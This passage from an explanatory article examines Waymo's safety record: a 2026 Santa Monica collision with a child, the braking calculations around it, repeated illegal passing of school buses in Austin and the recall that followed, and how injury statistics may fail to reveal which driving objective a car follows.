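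Simulation can supply some evidence sooner. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that even a careful driver can't always escape other people's mistakes, although the result depends on how realistic the simulation was.

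### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger and was empty. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of a car in a queue and ran across the road from between it and a large SUV. She reported minor injuries and didn't need to go to hospital by ambulance.

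Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph before hitting a child, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If both braked at 8 m/s², the human would have started braking about a quarter of a second later than the car. The Robot Report noted that the claim was difficult to verify because Waymo had released no video.

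The 14 mph figure compares reactions, and a careful person might also have approached more slowly. Over a fixed distance, steady braking takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed, whatever that speed is. If the Waymo slowed from 17 to 6 mph, then a car that began braking at the same point would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been travelling at less than

$$\sqrt{17^2-6^2}\approx 15.9\text{ mph}$$

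This assumes she would have been in the same place, which is uncertain because she was running and a slower car would have arrived later.

The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before it. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier, but these numbers alone don't show that. A car could leave the zone at 15 mph and reach 17 mph before braking with a gentle acceleration of less than 1 m/s².

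In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco, pointed out that Waymos follow the speed limit, unlike many drivers in school zones, and that a faster car would have done more harm. A car may still need to drive below the limit when it passes a line of vehicles that could hide a child, and how far below depends on how its objective weighs a few seconds of delay against a small chance of a collision.

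The board's March 2026 preliminary account gives no probable cause. A Reuters report of 9 November in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), mentions NHTSA's investigation but gives no outcome.

The person hurt was outside the car, as in the Uber crash in Tempe and the Cruise crash in San Francisco. Waymo counts the collision as one injury crash in its statistics, and would have counted it the same way if the impact had been at 14 mph.

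### Stopping for school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, and stay stopped. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do this in Austin. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a bus while students were getting off. In a November email to Waymo, NHTSA cited 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented, and asked whether the company had stopped operating at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

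Waymo updated its software on 17 November and said it believed the cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. But the school district reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the defect as cars stopping, or beginning to stop, and then setting off again while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. A test that ended once the car had stopped would not have revealed this defect.

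NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a different kind of incident in Austin, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It prompted remote staff to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals, and drove past after an agent in Michigan answered "No". Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was loading, so a policy trained only to copy these drivers would learn to break the law.

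In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the update. The inquiry covered 2,895 vehicles. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Waymo's claim that its cars do better than human drivers could still be true. A car that passes one bus in 1,000 would do better than people who pass one in 100, but every such pass is illegal. Injury statistics don't reveal these violations, since Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

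Another failure to follow rules could have endangered riders more directly. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because the software might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving, according to NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall.

### One record, many possible objectives

Waymo's low injury rate results from its whole service, including the sensors, the choice of streets, the remote staff, the cars' crash protection and the tests before each release. The objective is only one part of this, and quite different objectives could produce the same record.

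Suppose one objective gives equal weight to injuries inside and outside the car, and another counts only injuries to passengers. As with Li and Okhrin's two costs, these objectives would lead to different choices mainly when the car has to decide whom to endanger. If that decision arises once in 50 million miles, Waymo's cars would have faced it about five times so far. Even if the two objectives led to different choices every time, five crashes would be hard to notice among 183.

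A change of objective could also go unnoticed in crash records. Waymo combines the results of all its software releases because separating them would leave too few crashes to analyse. If one release doubled the rate of serious-injury crashes, cars running it would be expected to have about 0.1 more such crashes over 10 million miles.

Investigators could learn more from a single car's log if it recorded the manoeuvres the planner considered, what it predicted for each and how it scored them. For the Atlanta taxi, such a log might show whether the software detected the car coming up behind, and whether moving out of the way would have scored better or worse than staying at the red light.
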